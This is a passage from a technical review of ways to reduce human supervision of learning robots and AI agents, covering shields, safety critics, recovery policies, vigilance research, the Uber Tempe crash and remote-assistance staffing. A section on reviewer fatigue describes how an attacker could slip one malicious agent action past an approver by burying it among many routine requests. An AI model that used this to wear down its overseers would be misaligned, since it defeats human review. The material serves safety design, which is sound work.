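The assumption is also hard to check. A designer could estimate L by trying the mentor's actions in slightly different situations and counting catastrophes, but the method is supposed to avoid such trials. L matters because the regret bound is proportional to it. The example with a total added risk of 0.16 used L = 1. If L were 10, the bound would be above 1 and therefore meaningless.

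### Do the questions become rare soon enough?

In the algorithm from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, the share of steps with a query falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions. Halving that share requires a run 16 times as long in one dimension and about 4 million times as long in ten. The positions of a robot arm's joints, a cup and a person's hand easily add up to more than ten dimensions, so an agent that had to ask this often would, in practice, never become self-sufficient.

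Even in one dimension, the agent doesn't ask less often as a run of known length goes on, because most of its questions are random queries, which are equally likely at every step. With 32,000 queries in a million steps and one step per second, the mentor would have to answer about every 30 seconds for more than 11 days. If the run's length is unknown, the agent can plan for a short run and double the planned length each time it gets there, so that its questions become rarer in stages.

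These figures come from worst-case bounds, so a real agent might need far fewer questions. For example, an arm that repeats similar movements visits only a small part of the possible situations. Plaut and colleagues also suggest starting with recorded data, so the agent doesn't have to cover the whole space with queries. The dependence on dimension isn't specific to catastrophes, though, as they note that an earlier bound by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent for environments where every error is recoverable. Lower figures will probably require stronger assumptions about how situations resemble each other.

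Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider it impractical to provide a human supervisor for every deployed system, and replace the mentor with an option to do nothing. Their agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations. Doing nothing always gives a reward of 0. Following the policy gives at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the possible loss grows with distance from familiar situations. If the policy's reward is 0.5 in a familiar situation and can fall by 0.1 per unit of distance, the worst result at a distance of 20 is −1.5. The agent can tolerate a few losses of that size, so it experiments within a limited distance and stops wherever it finds that acting is harmful.

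If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, this agent's average regret approaches zero without asking any questions, but its regret bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If every situation is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, and the agent must remain inactive at every step. Like LazyDAgger, the method only works where the agent can safely stop.

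## Which safety work can be done without a person?

Liaw and Plaut replaced the mentor with the option to do nothing, but an agent that has to keep working needs another source of knowledge about danger. Designers can supply it in advance as a formal rule with a model of the environment, examples of failure, a safe state to return to, or recordings of the task. People still have to prepare this information, and it largely determines which dangers the agent can avoid by itself.

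### Shields need a rule and a model

A shield is a program that stops an agent's unsafe actions. It does the same job as a Blocker, but an algorithm computes it from a formal rule, so nobody has to label examples. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time, such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". The designer also provides an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that covers everything that could follow each action but doesn't need to include probabilities or rewards.

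In the invented grid below, a robot starts in the top left square and must never enter the lava. On ice, it keeps sliding in the same direction until it hits a wall.

| Start | Ice | Lava |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Floor | Goal |

The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows, and works backwards from the lava. A robot that slides onto the ice from the left will end up in the lava whatever it does next, so the algorithm marks that situation as unsafe too. The shield therefore blocks "right" in the start square, one step before the slide begins. The robot can still go down and then right twice to reach the goal. The shield also allows it to move up onto the ice from the floor below, because the wall stops it there and it can go back.

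Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves as the model allows, from the first step of training and with any learning algorithm. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, under the model, the agent could no longer be certain of avoiding a violation afterwards. In one example, a water tank must stay below 100 litres, the inflow can add 2 litres per second, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield doesn't let the agent open the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds could add 6 more litres.

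In a 9×9 grid with walls and bombs, computing the shield took two seconds, and only agents without it were penalized for breaking the rules. In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. A shield for the Atari game Seaquest made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, with no loss of performance, but it read the depth and oxygen level from the simulator's internal state, while the agent had only the screen. A shield for a robot arm in a kitchen would need another program to find people's hands in a camera image, and the guarantee would not cover that program's mistakes.

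Many environments are too unpredictable for a rule with no exceptions, so later shields limit the probability of harm. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the model automatically from a simulated grid and computes the risk of every action in every state. In a slippery grid with lava, the researchers capped the acceptable risk at 1% or 0.1%, which determined how far the agent had to stay from the lava.

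Suppose each move has a 5% chance of carrying the robot one square closer to the lava. Next to the lava, the risk is 5%, which both the 1% and 0.1% thresholds exclude. With one free square in between, the robot would have to slip twice in a row, so the risk is about 0.25%, which only the 1% threshold allows. But if the shield judges each action separately, a robot that takes 100 steps at 0.25% risk each still has about a 22% chance of ending up in the lava.

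The designer may also not know the probabilities. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the designer knows which transitions are possible, and the system estimates how likely they are while the agent explores. The shield can be very restrictive at first and becomes less so as the estimates improve. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a set of plausible probabilities instead of a single estimate, and guarantees safety with high confidence throughout learning. Its experiments show that shields based on single estimates can violate the safety requirement, because an estimate can be too low. In the slippery grid, for example, the single best estimate of the slip rate after 20 moves without a slip is zero, but the true rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes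 about 300 moves without a slip, and the robot needs to make them somewhere a slip would do no harm.

### Safety critics need examples of failure

For a robot that works from camera images, writing down an accurate model may be impossible. A network can instead learn to predict danger from examples. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use a safety critic, which is a value function for harm instead of reward:

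Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if state s violates a safety constraint and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ_risk makes distant violations count for less. If a collision is certain in five steps and γ_risk is 0.8, Q_risk is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. When Q_risk for the proposed action exceeds a threshold, a second policy, the recovery policy, takes control to reduce the risk. With a threshold of 0.3, it would take control five steps before the collision. If γ_risk were 0.5, it would take control only one step before, which is too late for anything that brakes slowly. But if γ_risk is too high, the estimated risk spreads to so many states that the critic can't separate safe ones from unsafe ones.

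Both the critic and the recovery policy train on recorded violations before the agent starts its task. Thananjeyan and colleagues produced these violations by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle from various positions, or by adding noise to an arm's movements near blocks it could topple. They used 20,000 recorded steps in the block task, though 1,000 were enough for good performance. Results were much worse without any advance training. Somebody therefore has to cause failures on purpose, which is acceptable if they topple blocks but not if they injure people.

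The agent also has to learn from steps on which the recovery policy replaced its action. Thananjeyan and colleagues record the action the agent proposed and what happened after the replacement. The agent then learns that when it proposes driving at a wall, it is steered away and usually earns little reward. When they recorded the replacement action instead, the agent rarely completed its task. Abel and colleagues used a similar method in their grid with lava pits, since the agent there received no sign that a person had stepped in.

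Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks. It was three times as high in a test on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, but that test had only three runs per method. More successes can offset more violations in this ratio, so it is a poor measure when a single violation would be a catastrophe.

Recovery RL has no formal safety guarantee, because it relies on a learned critic being accurate and a learned recovery policy reducing the risk. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had predicted the danger but the recovery policy had failed to avert it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that in such cases the critic could alert a human supervisor instead. The critic would then be an agent-gated trigger based on danger rather than novelty, but this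 would only work if the supervisor could respond in time.

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to robots that have learned a task from demonstrations and are improving through practice. The goal is to prevent failures that a person would have to fix, such as breaking something or pushing it out of reach. A learned model predicts whether the next few steps will lead to such a failure, and a recovery policy takes over if the predicted risk is too high. People have to demonstrate the task done properly, failures, and escapes from near-failures. The recovery policy stays fixed during practice because there are too few failures to retrain it on.

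This reduced such failures by 73.1% on average and improved performance by 11.3% on a real robot arm that pushed fragile objects, avoided a moving obstacle and played a simple form of football. Li and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much the agent's performance improves, but it assumes that the recovery policy picks safe actions with high probability, which is what a designer would want proved.

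### Reset policies need a state to return to

A person supervising a robot in training spends much of the time putting things back after each attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a second policy to do this. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then tries to return everything to the starting state. The designer has to define that state and reward the reset policy for reaching it. It must also be possible to return to the starting state from at least one state in which the task is done well.

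The reset policy can also prevent some accidents. Before the forward policy acts, the algorithm checks the reset policy's value for the proposed action. If the reset policy receives a reward of 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, this value is roughly the probability that it can undo the action. When the value is below a threshold Q_min, the algorithm blocks the action and switches to the reset policy. It permits more actions as the reset policy improves. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, the algorithm calls for a "hard reset" by a person.

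In a small grid, the agent needed 78% fewer hard resets with Q_min at 0.4 than at 0, and took no more steps to learn the task. In a simulated task where an arm pushed a puck, the agent eventually earned as much reward as one that got a hard reset after every attempt, with half as many hard resets. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets, and its final reward was higher because it wasted less time in places it couldn't leave. Allowing more attempts before calling a person reduced hard resets further, but too many attempts lowered the reward in the puck task, because the agent learns nothing while stuck.

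This method doesn't guarantee safety either. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has to enter a dangerous state, or a similar one, before it learns to avoid it. Being able to return to its starting position also doesn't make an agent safe. A kitchen arm can hit someone and still return, and a reset policy rewarded only for reaching that position would still earn its reward. The method also counts all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

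Later researchers have found other ways to reduce resets. In simulation, PAINT learned to recognise irreversible states and call for help. Another approach is to choose tasks that undo each other, so that finishing one sets up the next. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) mentions a robot hand that trained this way for more than 60 hours without human resets. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents (language models that write and run programs) wrote the reset routines for real robots. One routine finds a graphics card on a motherboard, pulls it out, checks its grip and moves the card to a parking position. It can retry after a failure. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) uses vision-language models to run the whole practice loop.

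Telrandhe and Sharma measured how much human help such practice needs, using a cheap home-built arm that moved a cube into a tray and back. They compared two rules for when to call a person. Under the first, the arm called only when the cube was out of reach, and it succeeded in 79% of attempts. Under the second, it also called after two failures in a row. It succeeded in 66% of attempts and called twice as often per success. An attempt right after a failure was about as likely to succeed as any other, so stopping to call a person brought no benefit. Most of the extra human time under the second rule went into retrieving cubes the arm had knocked out of reach. The test covered only 51 minutes of robot time in five sessions, so the difference between the rules could easily be chance.

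### Detecting that a robot has stopped making progress

Shields and safety critics detect danger, but a robot can be safe and still make no progress. Deng, Gao and colleagues built *UniIntervene* to deal with such stalling. It estimates progress with a value V, which a network learns from recordings of successful and failed attempts. V rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a successful recording and stays at 0 throughout a failed one.

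A single low value isn't a good reason to intervene, because V can dip briefly while the robot adjusts its grip. The system therefore looks at the trend over the last eight steps:

R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago, and 0.005 is the progress expected at each step. If V has been stuck at 0.3, each step falls short by 0.005, and R is about 0.02. If V has instead risen by 0.01 per step to reach 0.3, R is about −0.02. A network learns to predict R, and the system takes over when the prediction reaches zero, which means recent progress has been too slow.

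The system then decides where to move the robot. For each task, it keeps a memory of 120 to 240 pairs of states. Each pair contains an earlier state and a much higher-value state that the robot reached soon afterwards in the same run. The system finds the pair whose earlier state is most similar to the current one, and a recovery policy steers the robot towards the higher-value state in that pair for eight steps. This works less reliably if the memory contains nothing like the current problem.

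The researchers tested the system on a real robot arm with five tasks, including inserting a memory card, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. The baseline was HIL-SERL, in which a person decides when to take over. The intervention rate is the share of training steps under human control.

| Method | Human intervention rate | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 34.3% | 81% |
| HIL-SERL with failure-aware recovery | 24.6% | 77% |
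| HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 14.6% | 88% |

Human control falls sharply in all five tasks, but the gain in success is less certain. With 20 test attempts per task, success rates of 81% and 88% mean 81 and 88 successes out of 100, a difference that could be due to chance. The middle row is also a weak test of Li and colleagues' method, because Deng and colleagues predicted failures with an image classifier, whereas the original method uses a learned model to predict several steps ahead.

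### Recovery from a single demonstration

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the person's takeovers with simple geometric rules. Its system, AutoSERL, needs one recorded demonstration with two marked points: a safe position to retreat to and a later position where the robot is in firm contact with the object.

During training, the system compares the robot's position with a section of the demonstration that moves forward over time. If the nearest point in that section lies ahead and is more than 2 cm from the robot, the system moves the robot to within 5 mm of it. If the robot advances less than 5 mm along the demonstration in 20 steps while working near the object, the system returns it to the safe position and replays the movement between the two marked points. The system permanently stops intervening once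 the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions.

Without the last rule, performance on opening a drawer peaked and then declined, because the robot came to rely on the corrections or the system mistook small, careful movements for being stuck. Removing the replay made the robot do worse than it did with no interventions, because following the demonstration brought it close to failure with no way to recover.

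AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test attempts at each of six tasks, such as inserting a plug and hanging up a spoon. It needed no more training time than HIL-SERL on five of the tasks, and half as much on the spoon task. In most tests, everything started in the same place each time. The demonstration keeps the robot away from obstacles only if they haven't moved, so the robot wouldn't detect a person's hand in its usual path. Training also required someone to mark each attempt as a success or failure, and the comparison of training times leaves out that work.

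### Learning which controller should act

The help a robot needs changes as it learns. UniIntervene's modules are fixed before training starts, while AutoSERL switches its help off once. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues instead train a scheduler that repeatedly chooses among three controllers:

- the policy the robot is learning
- a correction that steers the robot back towards a successful demonstration
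- a program for the task, called CodePolicy, which combines ready-made movements using the estimated positions of objects

The scheduler learns the long-term value of each choice from the task reward, minus a penalty for each use of the correction or the program and another for long stretches of control. It can choose only controllers that have a workable plan.

If the program works well from the start, the scheduler may keep selecting it and never detect that the policy has improved. The system therefore regularly lets the policy act for a period without automated help. The policy passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. These periods get longer after several passes in a row, and shorter if the policy strays too far or a person has to step in for safety. When a robot learned to transfer a ring, the policy's share of control rose from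 36% to 91% as its own success rate rose from zero to 88%.

The researchers compared four methods on five real tasks, with 60 test attempts for each.

| Method | Human intervention rate | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.03% | 83.67% |
| AutoSERL | 14.29% | 73.67% |
| UniIntervene | 18.84% | 83.67% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 89.67% |

People thus made almost none of the corrections, and the robots also learned slightly better. AutoSERL did worse here than in its developers' own tests, partly because its rules use only the robot's position. In one attempt, the gripper closed without the ring, and the robot kept following the demonstrated path. CodePolicy could open the gripper and try again.

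Without that program, success fell to zero on both test tasks, the same as with no help at all. Without the correction towards the demonstration, success fell to about 50%. Choosing controllers at random with fixed probabilities gave 75% and 80%, compared with 88% and 85% for the trained scheduler. Most of the benefit therefore came from having good automatic helpers, and the scheduler added less. The human intervention rate doesn't include the time people spend preparing such a program for each new task.

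### What the intervention rates measure

Robots trained with UniIntervene++ needed about as much help as those trained with HIL-SERL, but nearly all of it came from automatic controllers rather than people. People or automatic controllers corrected the UniIntervene++ robots on 56.04% of steps, while people controlled the HIL-SERL robots on 54.03%.

Most of this help had little to do with danger. When Liu and colleagues analysed why people had to intervene with HIL-SERL, they listed four situations: the robot hovers around one spot, moves away from its target, meets an obstacle, or gets stuck near the object. Only the obstacle clearly involves a risk of damage. In the *Q-OIL* experiments, people also tended to step in after progress had stalled. UniIntervene's trigger detects only stalled progress. If an arm is making steady progress towards the shelf while someone reaches across its path,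 V keeps rising and the system doesn't intervene. None of these three systems' main results include a count of collisions, broken parts or near misses, so a low intervention rate shows that people did less work but is weak evidence that the robot was safe.

The rates also can't be compared between papers. HIL-SERL averaged 34.3% in UniIntervene's tests and 54.03% in UniIntervene++'s, although much the same researchers used the same model of robot arm. Some tasks differed, but the gap is just as clear on the shared ones. For wiping a whiteboard, people controlled 30.5% of the steps in one set of tests and 63.11% in the other, with a success rate of 85% both times. HIL-SERL lets the operator decide when to take over, so its rate probably depends heavily on the operator's habits. UniIntervene's rates are identical in both papers, at 10.9% for wiping the whiteboard and 15.8% for inserting a tube,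 which suggests that the later comparison combined old measurements for UniIntervene with new ones for HIL-SERL.

A person also remains responsible for safety in both versions of UniIntervene. The original algorithm checks at every step whether the person has flagged something unsafe. With UniIntervene++, most human takeovers came early in training, when the policy had little training and could get into unsafe states. In a two-hour run, 0.77% is less than a minute at the controls, but the person can't know when that minute will come. Unless another device detects the danger, someone has to watch for the full two hours. Neither paper reports how much time people spent watching.

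## Do people supervise well when they are seldom needed?

A supervisor who is needed for less than a minute in two hours still has to notice the problem, react in time and do the right thing. Most methods for reducing supervision assume the supervisor will do all three, and many of their experiments use a trained program as the supervisor, so they don't test whether a person would. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people keep watch.

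### Watching for something that rarely happens

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in their historical review, *The vigilance decrement*, that people detected fewer double steps after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

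According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline in vigilance typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it within the first 15. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call it one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although nobody has fully explained it.

Signal detection theory offers two explanations for a missed signal. Every event gives the observer some evidence of danger, which varies at random but is higher on average for dangerous events. The observer's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages for dangerous and harmless events, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the observer reports a danger. Misses become more common if sensitivity falls or the criterion rises. They also become more common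 if the observer looks away or daydreams, which is hard to distinguish in the data from the other two causes.

In one experiment from the 1960s, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk varied from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were rarer, people detected a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms. People became more reluctant to report during the session, but their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell whether a row had a larger disk, did not fall. Other experiments did find a loss of sensitivity. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes recent arguments that this reluctance to report explains much of the decline in detection over time.

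A high criterion can even be rational. An observer who wants to minimise the expected cost of errors should report a danger when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a dangerous event as from a harmless one, where

β = (1 − p)/p × C_false/C_miss

p is the share of events that are dangerous, C_false the cost of a false alarm, and C_miss the cost of a miss. The table shows the results for an observer with d′ = 2, assuming the evidence follows normal distributions.

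| Dangerous events | Cost of a miss | Dangers caught | Harmless events stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | Same as a false alarm | 76% | 10% |
| 2% | Same as a false alarm | 17% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 200 false alarms | 96% | 38% |

If 2% of an agent's actions are dangerous, a supervisor who tries to be right as often as possible will miss five out of six dangerous actions. To catch nearly all of them, the supervisor would have to interrupt more than a third of the harmless actions, which few people would keep up for long.

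### Relying on a machine that usually works

People also watch less closely when they trust a machine. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, summarises research on this "automation complacency". Researchers have found it in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, so they tend to supervise more reliable systems less attentively.

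The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to handle the hardest cases with skills that have faded from lack of practice. Agent-gated methods create the same situation when they work well, because the agent handles the routine steps and calls the supervisor only when something is unfamiliar or risky.

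Even experienced robot operators in the *Q-OIL* experiments moved the arm further from its goal in 30% of takeovers, so practice alone does not guarantee good corrections.

### How long drivers take to regain control

The best measurements of reaction times come from automated cars that signal the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. Mean takeover times ranged from about 0.7 to 19.8 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that the average of these means was 2.72 seconds.

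Much of that range reflects how much time drivers were given to take over. In one experiment, people braked 0.87 seconds after a bright red stop sign appeared, and in another they took 19.8 seconds to take over when the car gave them a 60-second countdown. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found mean takeover times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds, and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. A slow takeover therefore doesn't always mean the driver couldn't have reacted faster.

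Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a phone or doing something else that required looking away from the road. They were faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, or if the car alerted them with sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal.

Liang and colleagues point out that the distribution of takeover times has a long tail of slow drivers, so a car designed to allow only the average time leaves many people with too little. They also define takeover time as ending at the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, before the driver has dealt with the danger. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes drivers who pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision.

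Earlier reviews suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over, and that ten seconds are probably enough. But in road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars gave only about half a second of warning before they left their lane.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video of the operator.

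| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 45 mph | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but never classifies her as a pedestrian | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still not braking | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Still not braking | Starts to steer |

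The operator had been streaming a video throughout and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

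Uber had made the operator's attention more important by removing other protections. The software delayed emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take control. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake just to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking because the radars might interfere with each other. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one.

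Even an operator watching for a signal from the car would have had little chance of taking over in time, because the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, less than half the average takeover time in the simulator studies. Only someone watching the road could have reacted early enough, but Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times. Supervisors rarely reviewed the camera footage that could have shown them whether operators were paying attention.

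When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two operators in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that sends an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and phased out the delay in its own software.

### One person and a queue of robots

Calling a person only when needed avoids the long watch, and it also lets one person serve many machines. But the machines then have to wait for each other. If requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and one person can answer them at an average rate μ, the standard formula for the average wait before help begins is

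W = ρ/(μ − λ), with ρ = λ/μ

where ρ is the share of time the person is busy. (The formula also assumes that the length of each job varies randomly, with many short jobs and a few long ones.) Suppose each robot asks for help three times an hour and each request takes one minute on average, so the person can answer 60 an hour.

| Robots | Requests per hour | Time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
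| 10 | 30 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 15 | 45 | 75% | 3 minutes |
| 18 | 54 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 19 | 57 | 95% | 19 minutes |

Adding the nineteenth robot more than doubles the wait. With twenty, the formula gives no finite wait. In practice, the queue would stop growing because waiting robots make no new requests, but they would also do no work.

Sharing operators makes waits much shorter. If ten people answer requests from 180 robots in a single queue, each person is still busy 90% of the time, but the average wait falls from nine minutes to about 40 seconds. Sharing helps less when requests come in bursts, for instance when one road closure stops many cars at once.

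*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives each robot a priority score at every step to decide which one to help first when several are waiting. A free person goes to the unassisted robot with the highest score and stays for a minimum time, which prevents rapid switching. The paper's preferred scoring rule ranks stuck robots first, then those in unfamiliar situations, then those likely to get stuck. Early in training, stuck robots wait instead, because people can teach the fleet more by steering robots that still work.

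They judge such rules by the return on human effort:

(M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

where M is the number of people and N the number of robots. Reward is 1 for each completed task, and human time is in hundreds of steps. Suppose ten people help 100 robots complete 5,000 tasks with 20,000 steps of human time. The return is 0.1 × 5,000/201, or about 2.5. If another rule achieves 6,000 tasks with 60,000 steps, its return is only about 1.0. The measure rewards saving effort, but a robot that damages something lowers it only through lost work.

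In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, the preferred rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. The supervisors were trained programs, and Hoque and colleagues assume that people always know what is happening and can switch between robots instantly. The simulations therefore provide evidence about which robot to help, but not about how well a busy person would help it. In a test with four real arms and two people, the advantage was small, probably in part because people chose arbitrarily between equally good ways to push a block, so the robots were often uncertain even when they didn't need help.

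*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that an agent may find the answer itself while it waits, which makes its request less urgent. It is best to answer the most important questions first if every question needs a person, takes equally long to answer and leaves the agent with nothing else to do.

Dividing the work between people can also reduce switching. In *HELP* (2026), two people supervise twelve robots. One walks among them, resets objects and flags robots that need help, while the other takes control remotely.

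### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxis are probably the best-known example of a few people helping many machines. In early 2026, seven self-driving companies, including the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. In nearly all cases, the staff give advice, such as a path around an obstacle, and the vehicle decides whether to follow it. Tesla also lets its staff drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

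In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice not control*. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, though some of the vehicles will be parked or charging. The agents don't monitor particular cars. According to Waymo's letter, they work as a common pool and answer requests in seconds, and the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies. Zoox tracks how busy its staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary, which keeps waiting times from rising steeply.

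Nobody outside the companies knows how often the vehicles ask for help. All seven refused to disclose this, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. The staffing figures give only a rough upper limit. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer up to 8,400 an hour, or about one for every three miles driven.

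Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles, so its cars are very safe with this arrangement. Unlike Uber's test car, they don't depend on a person to avoid a collision. But a remote agent's mistake can still matter. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information.

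### Can more requests make an agent less safe?

If requests tire the supervisor, a cautious agent could be more dangerous than one that asks less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a computer model of a person who approves a coding agent's actions. It is a simulation, not an experiment with people. A program gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

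r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 reviews, 60% after 45 and only 20% after 65.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge.

| Capacity C | Safest share of actions to send | Dangers missed at that share | Dangers missed if all are sent |
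|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Harmless requests use up attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In the simulation, with C at 25, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A guard that sent 26% stopped it every time until there were about 100 routine actions.

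The result follows from the assumption that people tire in this way. The model also leaves out recovery after a break and assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. Turan acknowledges that the curve's shape needs testing on real reviewers. The exact percentages are therefore of little use to a designer, but the model shows why extra checks do not always add safety.

### What helps

Direct experimental evidence supports short breaks. In one study that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in both detection and reaction speed. Companies' practices vary widely. May Mobility gives its remote staff ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora uses 12-hour shifts with breaks. The laboratory results may not fully apply to remote staff, because they answer calls instead of watching continuously.

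Batching questions reduces the time people spend switching between tasks, much as LazyDAgger's fewer, longer takeovers do. A system should batch only questions that can wait, so it should never delay a warning about an imminent collision.

When a person has to react quickly, the machine should alert them early and use sound or vibration. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving* found that takeover alerts shortened response time by about 65%. But Liang and colleagues note that if an alert comes too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. They propose predicting how long the particular driver will need in the current situation and adding a margin. This looks promising but still needs testing.

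A machine that can wait in a safe state removes most of the time pressure on its supervisor. Aurora requires that a truck remain safe if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the motorway. Some researchers cited in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* recommend that a car stop automatically, without asking the driver, in situations where drivers almost never regain stable control. Stopping makes a slow answer much less dangerous, but it doesn't protect against a wrong answer or a danger the machine fails to recognise.

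Planted test cases are staged dangers that a supervisor has to catch among the real ones. In airport security, for example, software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Planted cases would probably help, because in the vigilance experiments people detected a larger share of signals when signals were more common, and feedback slowed the decline in detection over time. If one action in 10,000 is really dangerous, planting one staged danger per 100 actions makes dangers about 100 times as common, but it will probably also increase false alarms.

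Planted cases also measure how well the supervisor is doing. A person who catches 90 of 100 planted dangers is missing about 10% of dangers of that kind, which no one could tell from a low intervention count. We can infer little from this estimate about dangers that the designers did not think to stage.

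## How is the approval burden being cut for AI agents that act on computers?

An AI coding agent may ask a developer to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day, whereas a person supervising a nearly reliable machine spends most of the time waiting for something to go wrong.

These agents are language models connected to software tools that let them run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages. Companies train the models partly by reinforcement learning before release, but most agents don't learn from each approval as they work. Refusing an action stops it once but doesn't make the agent less likely to propose it in the next session. Unlike with robots that learned from takeovers, the number of requests therefore doesn't fall with practice, and designers have to reduce it in other ways. The trade-off between human time and safety is otherwise the same. Checking every command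 takes up much of the time the agent was meant to save, but an unchecked agent can delete the wrong database.

### What people do with permission prompts

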